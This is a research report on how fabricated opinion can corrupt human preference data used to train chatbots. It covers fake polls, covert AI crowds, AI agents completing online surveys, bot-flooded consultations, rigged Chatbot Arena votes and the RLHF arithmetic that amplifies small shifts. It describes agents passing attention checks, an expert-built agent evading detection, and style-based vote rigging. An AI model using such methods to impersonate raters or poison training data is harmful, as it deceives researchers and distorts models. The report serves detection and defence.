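A campaign can change perceived consensus without a crowd of accounts if it supplies a believable number. In August 2026, Median Strategies, a previously unknown American firm, admitted that it had faked its election polls and called the operation a "short-term social experiment". AAPOR (2026), the American association of opinion researchers, stated that the responses were "simply made up". Berkemeyer reports in *Meet The Fraud Pollster Who Boosted Socialist With Fake Stats* that a 21-year-old, Rahil Prakash, created the firm alone with the help of AI. The article draws on an interview Prakash gave to the Guardian and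 is vague about AI's role.

One of the polls put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half a point. Another put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nearly 12 points ahead of a challenger. Bass cited it as evidence that the campaign was "gaining momentum" and deleted the post after the fraud became public.

The polls spread quite widely, but their measured effects were small. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) found that the Wisconsin and Nevada polls drew little reaction. After Bass shared the Los Angeles poll, the price of a bet on the mayor's re-election rose from about 63 to 65 cents on Kalshi, a prediction market. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne, which collect polls, left out Median's because the firm did not answer questions about its methods. FiftyPlusOne's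 head of research, Mary Radcliffe, admitted that plausible answers might have been enough to get the polls included.

Nobody measured whether the polls changed any voter's mind. An effect would have been difficult to detect in Wisconsin because, according to Axios, many people already considered Hong the favourite. But the case shows how a rater could form a false belief about majority opinion without reading a fake comment, by hearing it from a politician or newspaper they have good reason to trust.

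### How few people a campaign may reach

The best data on reach come from the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts that appeared in their feeds. The most exposed 1% of these users accounted for 70% of exposures to the campaign's posts, the figure Schroeder and colleagues cite, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people already likely to support its preferred candidate, Donald Trump.

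Posts from news media and politicians also far outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before the campaign with their views just before the vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight policy issues, in polarisation or in voting. The estimates were close to zero, at about 0.05 standard deviations for policy issues, and did not lean towards Trump.

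The study does not quite prove that there was no effect. It was not an experiment, because people chose whom to follow, and it covered only Twitter. Its tests could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of the 18 issue and polarisation measures. The shift that Donati and Song found after six opposing comments was smaller, at 0.118. An effect of that size could have gone undetected in 2016, although the study's low estimates make that unlikely.

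For preference data, the concentration of exposure may matter more than the missing effect. If fake opinion reached raters in the same pattern, 100 out of 1,000 raters would receive nearly all of it. Half of those 100 would have to switch sides to produce the one-in-twenty change in the rent-cap example, which seems too much to expect from a campaign of this kind.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment held the 2016 operation back, and that language models remove those limits. They are probably right about the volume and quality of the writing, but even well-written posts need people to share them. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people followed. The 2016 pattern may not hold for comments under a popular news story, because the story's readers can see them without anyone sharing them.

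### Groups of agents that people know are AI

Several experiments have tested whether a group of AI agents influences people more than one agent does. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. They told participants that the agents were AI, and had the agents support the participant's view on one topic and oppose it on the other. Every group of participants heard the same arguments, either from one agent or divided among several, so any difference between the groups had to come from the number of agents.

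| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards agents that disagreed, on a six-point scale | −0.16 | +0.51 | No significant difference from one agent |
| Participants who described some change of opinion after disagreement | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Participants who reported pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

Three agents moved people about two-thirds of a point further than one agent did. Five agents moved people no further than three, and more people rejected their arguments and moved away from their position. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom. This explanation fits the reports of pressure, but the researchers did not test it directly. When the agents agreed with the participant, five agents pushed people's existing opinions further toward the extreme than three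 did.

Participants with more agents felt more pressure to conform (normative influence), but they did not treat the agents' agreement as better evidence (informational influence). One person compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents made no significant difference on the topic of self-driving cars. The plateau at three agents resembles the one Asch found with human majorities, but results from five agents can't be extrapolated to several hundred accounts.

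Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied the pattern of agreement instead. Each of the 127 participants discussed a factual claim and a value question with three AI agents over four rounds, reporting their opinion on a 100-point scale as they went. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two supported the participant. The gradual-switch condition began like the minority condition, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

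On factual claims, the unanimous majority produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion, and a lone dissenter produced the smallest. By the end, the gradual switch had made people more confident than the lone dissenter had, perhaps because they took the growing agreement for accumulating evidence. On value questions, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Using a statistical model, Lee and Lee estimate the typical change in the gradual-switch condition at about 17.5 points for factual claims and about 11 for value questions. These figures count movement in either direction, including some away from the agents.

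Participants' explanations help make sense of that. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often concluded that someone was coordinating the agents, and held their own view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and listened to the one that disagreed, because it seemed more independent.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people questions that had a correct answer, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a guess, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Small panels improved accuracy more than a single adviser did, but larger ones brought no further gain. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much, even when they were wrong. A single dissenting adviser reduced this overreliance, as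 a single honest partner reduced conformity in Asch's experiments.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels a more human-like presentation, and conformity did not rise on average. But participants still knew that the advisers were AI, so the result does not show whether AI accounts that pass as human would have more influence than accounts openly identified as AI.

### When people do not know the crowd is artificial

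People who mistake AI agents for humans probably respond differently from people who know they are software. Someone who knows that five agents are software may assume that they all run on the same model and are only repeating one another, whereas five apparent strangers seem to draw on separate experience. People also care more about fitting in with other people than with software, although Song and colleagues found that software can produce some of the same discomfort. And on a value question such as whether to cap rents, people can treat their neighbours' apparent support as information about the community, which the output of five chatbots does not provide.

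Disclosing that agents are AI can also increase their influence. People often regard AI as knowledgeable, so on a factual question they might trust a panel of AI advisers more than a crowd of strangers. Experiments with disclosed agents therefore don't give a simple lower bound on how much a hidden crowd could influence people. They probably come closest to a lower bound on value questions, where being an AI gives an agent no obvious authority.

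Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, came closest to testing an unlabelled AI crowd. They formed groups of 24 in which zero to three-quarters of the members were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members met in random pairs without knowing whether their partner was a person. Both partners described the same abstract shape in writing, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the descriptions were.

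With only three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. When agents made up a third of the group, agreement fell by 23%, and at half it was 14.5% below the all-human level. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but the group adopted the agents' style and listed triangles and squares, whereas the group with three agents had settled on everyday images, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved further towards the agents' wording than the agents moved towards theirs.

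Afterwards, Chen and colleagues showed participants some of their exchanges and asked them to guess which partners had been AI. People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and more willing if it was close to what the rest of the group was writing. In the group with the most agents, people no longer resisted descriptions they thought were written by AI, yet they agreed less with the description the group had settled on, which suggests they conformed without being convinced.

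These results need caution. The statistical tests suggest that the study used a single main group at each proportion of agents, and that the group with the most agents had only six people. Salganik and colleagues' song experiment showed that identical groups can diverge widely by chance. The task of describing a shape also had nothing to do with politics, and the game scored people on matching their partners. Preference raters are not scored on matching a crowd, so much of the conformity in this game might not carry over to private ratings.

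People may suspect that they are dealing with a bot even when no account is labeled as one. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that placed one bot with accurate views in networks of human participants. Afterwards, 51% of the people in those networks reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22% in networks without one. The suspicion did little to protect them from influence. About 70% followed the bot at least once, and people also tended to follow others who shared its views.

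People also misjudge how many others are using AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 680 Americans discussed topics in small groups, some of which had AI writing tools. In groups without the tools, participants believed that about 14% of the others were using AI. In groups with them, participants estimated 38–44%, although 64–94% of members had used the tool at least once. All the participants were real people, so the experiment cannot show how well anyone spots a fake person. But it suggests that a suspicious reader would discount some genuine opinion and still accept a good deal of artificial text.

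No known experiment has surrounded people with an undisclosed AI crowd on a contested political question and then measured their private opinions, either immediately or weeks later. The Zurich accounts were covert, but they argued individually rather than as a crowd. Chen and colleagues used an unlabelled crowd that discussed shapes. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When Chen and colleagues repeated one condition with a weaker model, the agents influenced the group much less because their descriptions were less consistent from round to round. The strongest models of late 2026 might have more influence than these experiments found.

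### What a label changes

If deception makes a fake crowd more persuasive, labelling AI accounts should make it less persuasive. The main experiment on labels, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), surveyed 1,601 Americans who each read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

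But these people read one message that contained an argument, and learning who wrote an argument doesn't change how good it is. A count of supporters is useful only if the supporters are real. If a label revealed that 90 of 100 supportive comments came from one operator's software, a sensible reader would stop treating them as evidence of public support, though they might still find some of the arguments convincing. So a label might greatly reduce the influence of a fake majority even if it does little against persuasion by argument. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

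A field experiment on Reddit offers some evidence that people distinguish between humans and open bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small symbolic awards for their posts and comments, from accounts that looked either human or plainly automated. Each award came with a message that praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the user had won a lottery. They collected 2,442 observations, including a control group that received nothing.

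The awards did not make people more active, and those who won a bot's lottery wrote less afterwards than the control group. Recipients were more likely to send a private reply to an apparent human than to a bot. Oda and colleagues warn that the experiment may have been too small for its nine conditions, and they did not correct the results for multiple comparisons. They had ethical approval but, like the Zurich team, did not ask users for consent. An award is also a weak stimulus compared with a month of comments, and it conveys no position on any issue. At most, the results suggest that low-effort signals of approval may have lost some of their effect on Reddit, and that people still respond more to accounts they believe are human.

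AI accounts can broaden a discussion. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) placed AI agents in some of nine discussion threads among 221 students. Where the agents took part, the students' contributions covered a wider range of ideas, and the share of students who received no reply fell from 63% to 27% or less. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports a similar effect from a bot that introduced missing arguments, even when participants knew it was AI. Neither the agents nor the bot pushed a single opinion. The risk to preference data comes more from AI accounts coordinating behind one position than from their presence in a conversation.

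### Why weaker effects on value questions offer limited comfort

Contested preference data consist largely of value judgments, so Lee and Lee's finding that people's answers shifted less on value questions is reassuring for developers, but only somewhat. The answers still shifted, and the participants were talking to AI agents. When Franzen and Mader used human actors, opposite majorities produced a 38-point gap in answers to political questions. People's values are evidently open to influence when they believe that other people hold the majority view. The effect in Lee and Lee's experiment may therefore have been weak partly because the speakers were AI agents, and a covert crowd would remove that protection by passing as human.

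Facts and values are also harder to separate in a rating task than in a laboratory. The rater comparing two answers about a rent cap faces a value question, whether the city should adopt the cap, and factual questions, such as whether caps reduce the supply of housing and whether most residents support the policy. Answer B treats the cap as the mainstream position. A fake crowd could convince her that it is, and so change which answer she prefers without changing her values. In PRISM, people asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality, so beliefs about facts probably affect many ratings on political subjects.

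Distorted value judgments are also harder to correct than factual errors. If a crowd misleads raters about a fact, a developer can check their answers against a reliable source, but no such source exists for the right way to discuss a rent cap. A small shift shared by many raters would also look like ordinary public opinion.

Donati and Song's 0.118 standard deviations is probably still the best estimate of how much an undisclosed AI crowd shifts people's views on a value question. The chat experiments found larger shifts, but their participants talked live with agents that answered them directly, which few raters will have done with a fake crowd. The estimate would apply only to raters who had read the comments. If exposure is as concentrated as it was in 2016, the average shift across a whole pool of raters would be much smaller.

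## Bots and chatbots answering in place of people

A fake crowd can change ratings only if people read what it posts, but when bots or chatbots answer in place of people, software produces the ratings directly. Researchers debated how common this is for much of 2026. Their evidence comes from general research platforms, chiefly Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Prolific supplied PRISM's participants, but there are no comparable public figures on how often this happens on the data work platforms where AI companies hire most of their raters.

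### Scripts, agents and workers with chatbots

The word "bot" covers several things that damage data in different ways. A script is a program that follows fixed instructions, such as ticking boxes at random. People have used scripts to fill in online surveys for decades, and the answers tend to contradict one another. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that operates a web browser. It can read each question, keep track of its earlier answers and finish a survey on its own. A worker with a chatbot is a real person with a real account who pastes a question into ChatGPT and uses some of the reply.

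In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent answers, from partial mediation, in which a worker answers with a model's help. Lin warns that partial mediation can leave the model's slant in data that still look human. Removing every agent's answers from a dataset would not remove that slant.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that giving an agent a survey link and letting it fill in the form is fairly easy, but keeping it registered on a panel, the standing pool of people whom a survey company invites repeatedly, is much harder. The agent needs an account with a believable history, has to receive invitations, and must avoid checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys. Much of the argument about prevalence depends on this distinction.

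### What an agent can get past

The argument began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, had an AI agent answer survey questions as a series of invented Americans, each with an age, income, home state and party. Some of the questions were attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading, for instance by telling them which option to pick. The agent took 20 of these checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

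It also avoided traps for careless or non-human respondents, never claiming to have visited the moon or to live in a town that does not exist. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, the agent declined 97.7% of the time. Its one revealing mistake was naming the right capital for 74.8% of US states, which Westwood considers unrealistically good for a typical respondent.

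The pass rate applies to the content of the answers. To save time, Westwood ran most of the trials without the part of the system that clicks and types on a survey page, and the agent never joined a live panel. Rothschild and colleagues are right that this falls well short of showing that agents could take part repeatedly without detection. Their objection that Westwood withheld the code is only partly fair. Westwood released the code that generates the answers but, to prevent misuse, held back the scripts that enter them into a survey site. Outsiders would need those scripts to test the agent on a real platform.

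For preference data, how closely the agent follows instructions matters more than its pass rate. When Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, the share of responses naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. When told to favour one party, the agent backed that party's candidate for president at least 97% of the time but still reported its persona's own party affiliation, so checking the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have revealed the bias.

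The agent had leanings even without such instructions. It refused to endorse two statements on a scale measuring desire for social chaos, and Westwood thinks this was probably because of the model's safety training. In a replication of a well-known political science experiment, it guessed the researchers' hypothesis more than 84% of the time, and its answers then supported the hypothesis by 22 percentage points more than those of the original human participants. An agent comparing chatbot answers could presumably also guess what the developer hopes to see, and might favour cautious, polite answers without an operator telling it to.

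### How many fake answers it takes

Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents could have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake ones, all favouring the candidate who was behind, would have reversed the lead, and 55 to 97 would have moved the new result outside the margin of error.

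These numbers are small because the race was close. The same arithmetic applies to a comparison between two chatbot answers. Suppose 1,000 genuine raters compare two answers, and 550 prefer Answer A while 450 prefer Answer B. If 100 fake raters join and all choose B, the answers tie at 550 votes each, with fake raters making up about 9% of the sample.

More generally, if a share *p* of genuine raters prefers A, A loses its majority once fake raters who choose B make up 1 − 1/(2*p*) of the whole sample.

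| Genuine support for A | Fake votes for B per 1,000 genuine raters | Fake share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 55% | 100 | 9.1% |
| 60% | 200 | 16.7% |
| 80% | 600 | 37.5% |

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every fake chooses the same answer and the developer removes none. If the 100 fakes had voted at random, A's share would have fallen only from 55% to 54.5%. Random votes move a result toward an even split but can't reverse it. Fakes run by someone who wants a particular result are therefore far more dangerous than the same number run to earn money.

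### The dispute over how common it is

Westwood doubted that anyone could measure agents' exact share of survey panels, and did not claim that they dominate. But early in 2026, he and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination was already "real and substantial". *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) describes their evidence as an audit of one platform that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Rothschild and colleagues object that the audit came without its questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. They add that Westwood and Frederick do not seem to have used the standard measures against AI assistance first, so a typical researcher would probably see a lower rate.

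Two of the critics have ties to Prolific, which sells access to the respondents whose honesty is in dispute. Andrew Gordon works for the company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the critics' reply in May 2026. Neither these ties nor the rejection makes their distinction between kinds of contamination less useful.

Gordon also led the largest search for agents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms and ran an automated check for agents on each. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged respondents on MTurk also gave poor answers, which suggests they were old-fashioned scripts. When the researchers had three AI chatbots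 take the same survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all measures.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans had. The AI surveys came from only five systems, though, one of them Prolific's own. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to join the project, pointed out that outsiders can't verify its findings because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. Gordon's team also recruited people with high approval ratings, so a researcher who accepts anyone might find more AI agents.

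Zhang and colleagues, who had no such tie to Prolific, reported higher numbers. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that people almost never failed but ordinary AI agents often did. Then they ran the survey on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate was 8.6% on Verasight, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on MTurk.

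Zhang and colleagues do not attribute all of these failures to agents. A person at home may look up an answer or paste text, and some of the tests would flag that. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 people per platform. Still, the failing respondents shifted one result. At the end, everyone rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and MTurk respondents averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average dropped to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. This question was unusually sensitive to AI use, since people who use AI on surveys have an obvious reason to call it ethical.

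Neither of these studies provides much evidence about workers who use a chatbot for only some of their answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed them directly. They invited 767 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories for an earlier study, to share their records of completed tasks as well, and 408 supplied usable records. With both sets of records, the researchers could see what each worker had asked ChatGPT during a task. The data covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

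ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 1% of the submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable increase over the period. About 68% of the workers had submitted such an answer at least once, but 5% of them (21 people) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They paid the worker in all 60 cases where the instructions visibly banned AI and a payment decision followed.

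These are the best data available on assistance, but they come from volunteers, and someone who automates surveys for a living is unlikely to share evidence of it. About three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers did not observe. The true rate could therefore be higher than 1%. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than Prolific's workers in general. An AI model classified which exchanges counted as help, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of a human who checked 100 submissions.

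AI supplied an attitude, preference, evaluation or other personal response in 55% of assisted submissions, or roughly one in 180 of all submissions. Preference work may have a higher rate of assistance than the average, since assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and PRISM's participants spent 70 minutes on theirs. Lin reports that nearly a third of people doing text-heavy crowd work admit using language models.

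The estimates conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Fully automated respondents seem to have been rare on the better platforms in early 2026, and chatbot assistance was uncommon but did occur. If 1% of raters were fakes who all chose Answer B, Answer A's share would fall from 55% to about 54.5%, which would matter only in a very close comparison. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of agents or chatbot assistance.

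### Why an agent that works may go unused

An AI agent that can finish a survey may still not be profitable to run. Westwood estimated that it costs about $0.05 to have AI complete a typical survey that pays $1.50, which would make fraud very profitable, but this estimate leaves out the difficulty of getting and keeping accounts. Zhang and colleagues believe that the enrolment checks on platforms with low failure rates make it hard to launch many agents at once.

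They also held contests to see whether experts could build agents that passed their tests. Experts who did not know the tests built six agents, and the tests caught all six every time. Another expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent whose final version was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. An honest worker often gains little by asking a chatbot which of two options to pick, because clicking one is quicker.

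These barriers apply to people who want to make money, but someone who wants to change a result can afford a loss. At $6.23 each, the 100 fake raters who erase a 55% majority would cost $623 to run, plus the cost of obtaining 100 accepted accounts and getting them into the study. A political campaign or a company could easily afford that. The low rates on Prolific show that few people find AI survey fraud worthwhile, but not how the platform would cope with a determined operator, which no known study has tested on a live panel.

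Using AI agents to answer surveys is also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on a survey about AI. Three were built entirely from free software and models that run on a single powerful computer. These three cost nothing per survey except electricity, and they passed most of the checks. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026 and made no special effort to hide the agents, so the results probably understate what a skilled operator could do by the end of the year.

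### The vaping consultation

An open public consultation has no panel and pays nobody, so anyone with a political or commercial interest can try to flood it. In October 2023, the British government asked the public about its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. It received 118,756 responses and classed 90,835, about 76%, as the work of bots. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), these responses did not follow the order in which a person would fill in the form. Many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

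Officials discarded them and analysed the other 27,921. Of those who answered the question on restricting disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed there should be restrictions and 18% disagreed. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who study how commercial interests affect health, later used a freedom of information request to learn about the discarded responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on their work, states that all but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions, and that over 99.9% of them opposed the restrictions. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

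The campaign was much larger than it needed to be. If all 27,921 remaining respondents had answered the question, about 17,200 fake objections would have been enough for a tie. Whoever was responsible sent more than five times as many, all nearly identical, which probably made them easier to find. A smaller and more varied campaign might have gone unnoticed. Maani told the Guardian that the threat is future campaigns that are harder to catch.

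The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but nothing published so far proves it. Every flagged response contained only multiple-choice answers, which a simple script could have produced. The study does not identify the technology, and a press release from Gilmore's university, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (University of Bath, 2026), describes the responses as automated. The case is strong evidence that fake responses can reverse an apparent majority, but it doesn't show what AI can do.

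Maani and Gilmore could not verify the government's classification either, because the health department refused to release the technical data behind it and has not explained its detection methods in detail. They also could not establish who sent the responses, although they think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and is consistent with the tobacco industry's past behaviour. Some of the flagged responses might have come from real people, for instance through a campaign website that submitted a standard answer on behalf of each supporter. The traces the government describes make mass automation much more likely, but outsiders cannot check the exact count.

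Even without the fake responses, the consultation's respondents were not a representative sample of the public. The 79.6% figure describes only people who chose to take part, and people aged 35 to 54 were heavily overrepresented among them. A developer that invites open comments on how its model should behave would have the same problem even after deleting every bot response.

### Votes in public chatbot rankings

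Public rankings of chatbots are similarly open to anyone who wants to vote. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a score for each model. Companies advertise their models' rankings, and published collections of the votes are also used as preference data for training.

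The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, to keep voters from backing a favourite. Computer scientists who have studied this defence find it fairly weak, because a program can learn to recognise a model by its style. The program can vote for its chosen model whenever that model appears. It can also vote in contests between other models, because the site calculates all the scores together and lowering a rival's score helps as much as raising the favourite's.

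In simulations based on past votes, attackers could move a model up several places by adding fake votes equal to a tiny fraction of the total. This is an example of the table's first row, since neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. The simulations do not show that anyone has rigged the live site, where the operators can limit how often people vote and look for suspicious patterns. If the operators find a rigged batch, they can delete it and recalculate the ranking. It is harder for a developer to repair a model that has already been trained on a copy of the votes.

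### Detecting software and verifying people

No single test is likely to catch every fake respondent. Each of the nine agents that Rilla and colleagues tested failed at least one check, but different agents failed different ones. Written answers separated agents from people much better than response times, clicks or ratings on a scale did. This is a problem for preference data, which often consist only of a choice between two answers.

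Platforms' checks have the same gap. Sehgal and colleagues found that over half of the assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector for AI-written text covers only open questions. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, writes in an open letter that a newer check, launched in February 2026, looks for non-human behaviour on every question and was 100% accurate in the company's own tests. That should help against AI agents, but a worker who reads ChatGPT's opinion in another window and then clicks an option themselves would probably pass both checks, because they are behaving like a human. Asking raters to explain their choices would give a detector more text to analyse, but it takes longer and might tempt more people to use a chatbot.

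False positives become a serious problem when agents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters are agents, and a set of tests catches all 10 but also flags 2.4% of humans, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured in person. The tests would flag about 24 humans along with the 10 agents, so about 70% of the flagged raters would be real people. A developer that threw out these people's answers would lose little data, but a platform that closed their accounts would take away their income for no reason.

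Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses to their questionnaire came from people. Later papers attributed most of the bad answers to humans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Copying or pasting is also an ambiguous sign of chatbot use. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also copy text to translate it or save their work. Westwood warns that harder screening tests tend to exclude non-native speakers and people with less education. PRISM's participants already lean white, Western and educated, so such tests could make preference data less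 representative while removing few fake responses.

Vetting workers across many studies is more promising, because a few workers account for most of the assistance. When Sehgal and colleagues left out the top 5% of workers, the share of assisted submissions fell from 1% to 0.4%. They could identify these workers only because they had the chat histories, which a platform lacks, so it would have to rely on repeated warning signs. One failed test should not be enough, because if the 2.4% error rate applied independently to each study, about 70% of honest workers would fail at least once in 50 studies. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who dictate their answers or type unusually. Tracking workers across studies also means keeping a long record of their behaviour, and the workers would need a way to appeal.

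Some companies try to keep out fake respondents by verifying people when they join. Prolific checks identity documents. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes a stricter process for the company's American panel. Members need a mobile number from a major carrier and details that match public records, such as voter registration or car ownership, and they have to take surveys from the place where they registered. These requirements would make it expensive to create a hundred fake members. They also exclude people who appear in few public records, and they tie members' names to their opinions on subjects such as abortion, which could make them less willing to answer honestly.

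Verification proves who opened the account, but Westwood points out that it can't guarantee who completes the survey. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their study, 9 of 105 Verasight respondents failed at least one test, a significantly higher rate than among people tested in person. The nine may well have been verified humans who pasted text or used AI. Researchers can avoid open enrolment by inviting people by post at randomly chosen addresses, which Westwood considers probably immune to this kind of attack, although it is slower and costs more.

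Personhood credentials are a proposed way to verify people without revealing their names. An issuer, such as a government, would confirm that someone is a real person and give them one digital credential. That person could then prove cryptographically to a website that they hold a valid credential, without showing which one. A site could accept one vote per credential, which would suit open consultations and chatbot rankings, where a single operator can now pose as thousands of people.

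Privacy would depend on how well the system was built, and the issuer would still have to verify that each applicant is a real person, perhaps from identity documents or a face or iris scan. People who lack documents, distrust the issuer or don't own a suitable phone would be left out. An operator could also pay people for their credentials, though buying thousands of them would be slower and riskier than registering thousands of free accounts. A credential also wouldn't stop a worker from logging in as themselves and then asking a chatbot which answer to prefer.

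## How a shift among raters changes a trained model

How much a fake majority changes a model depends on how many preferences lean the same way and how training uses them. Two standard formulas are enough to estimate the effect for a single pair of answers, but the inputs have to be assumed.

### From the raters' split to the model's answers

The formula that turns a gap between scores into a probability is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

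P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks Answer A over Answer B, and *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which turns any number *z* into a probability between 0 and 1, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked.

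Developers use the formula in reverse to work out the scores from the raters' choices. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, the score gap that fits their choices is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. When 55% prefer A, the odds are 55 to 45 and the gap is 0.201.

The language model then trains to earn high scores while a penalty holds it near its earlier version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this stage, which in slightly different notation is:

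π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a set of probabilities for different answers. The trained policy π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a given question after training, and the reference policy π₀(*y*) is the same probability before training. The answer's score is *r*(*y*). β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the scores change the model more. *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

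*Z* cancels out when we compare two answers, so the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B equal its earlier odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The raters' odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22, raised to the tenth power are about 7.4, so the trained model gives A 88% of the time. With a β of 1, it would give A 55% of the time, as often as raters chose it. When β is small, a slim majority among raters can therefore become a large majority in the model's answers, even without any tampering.

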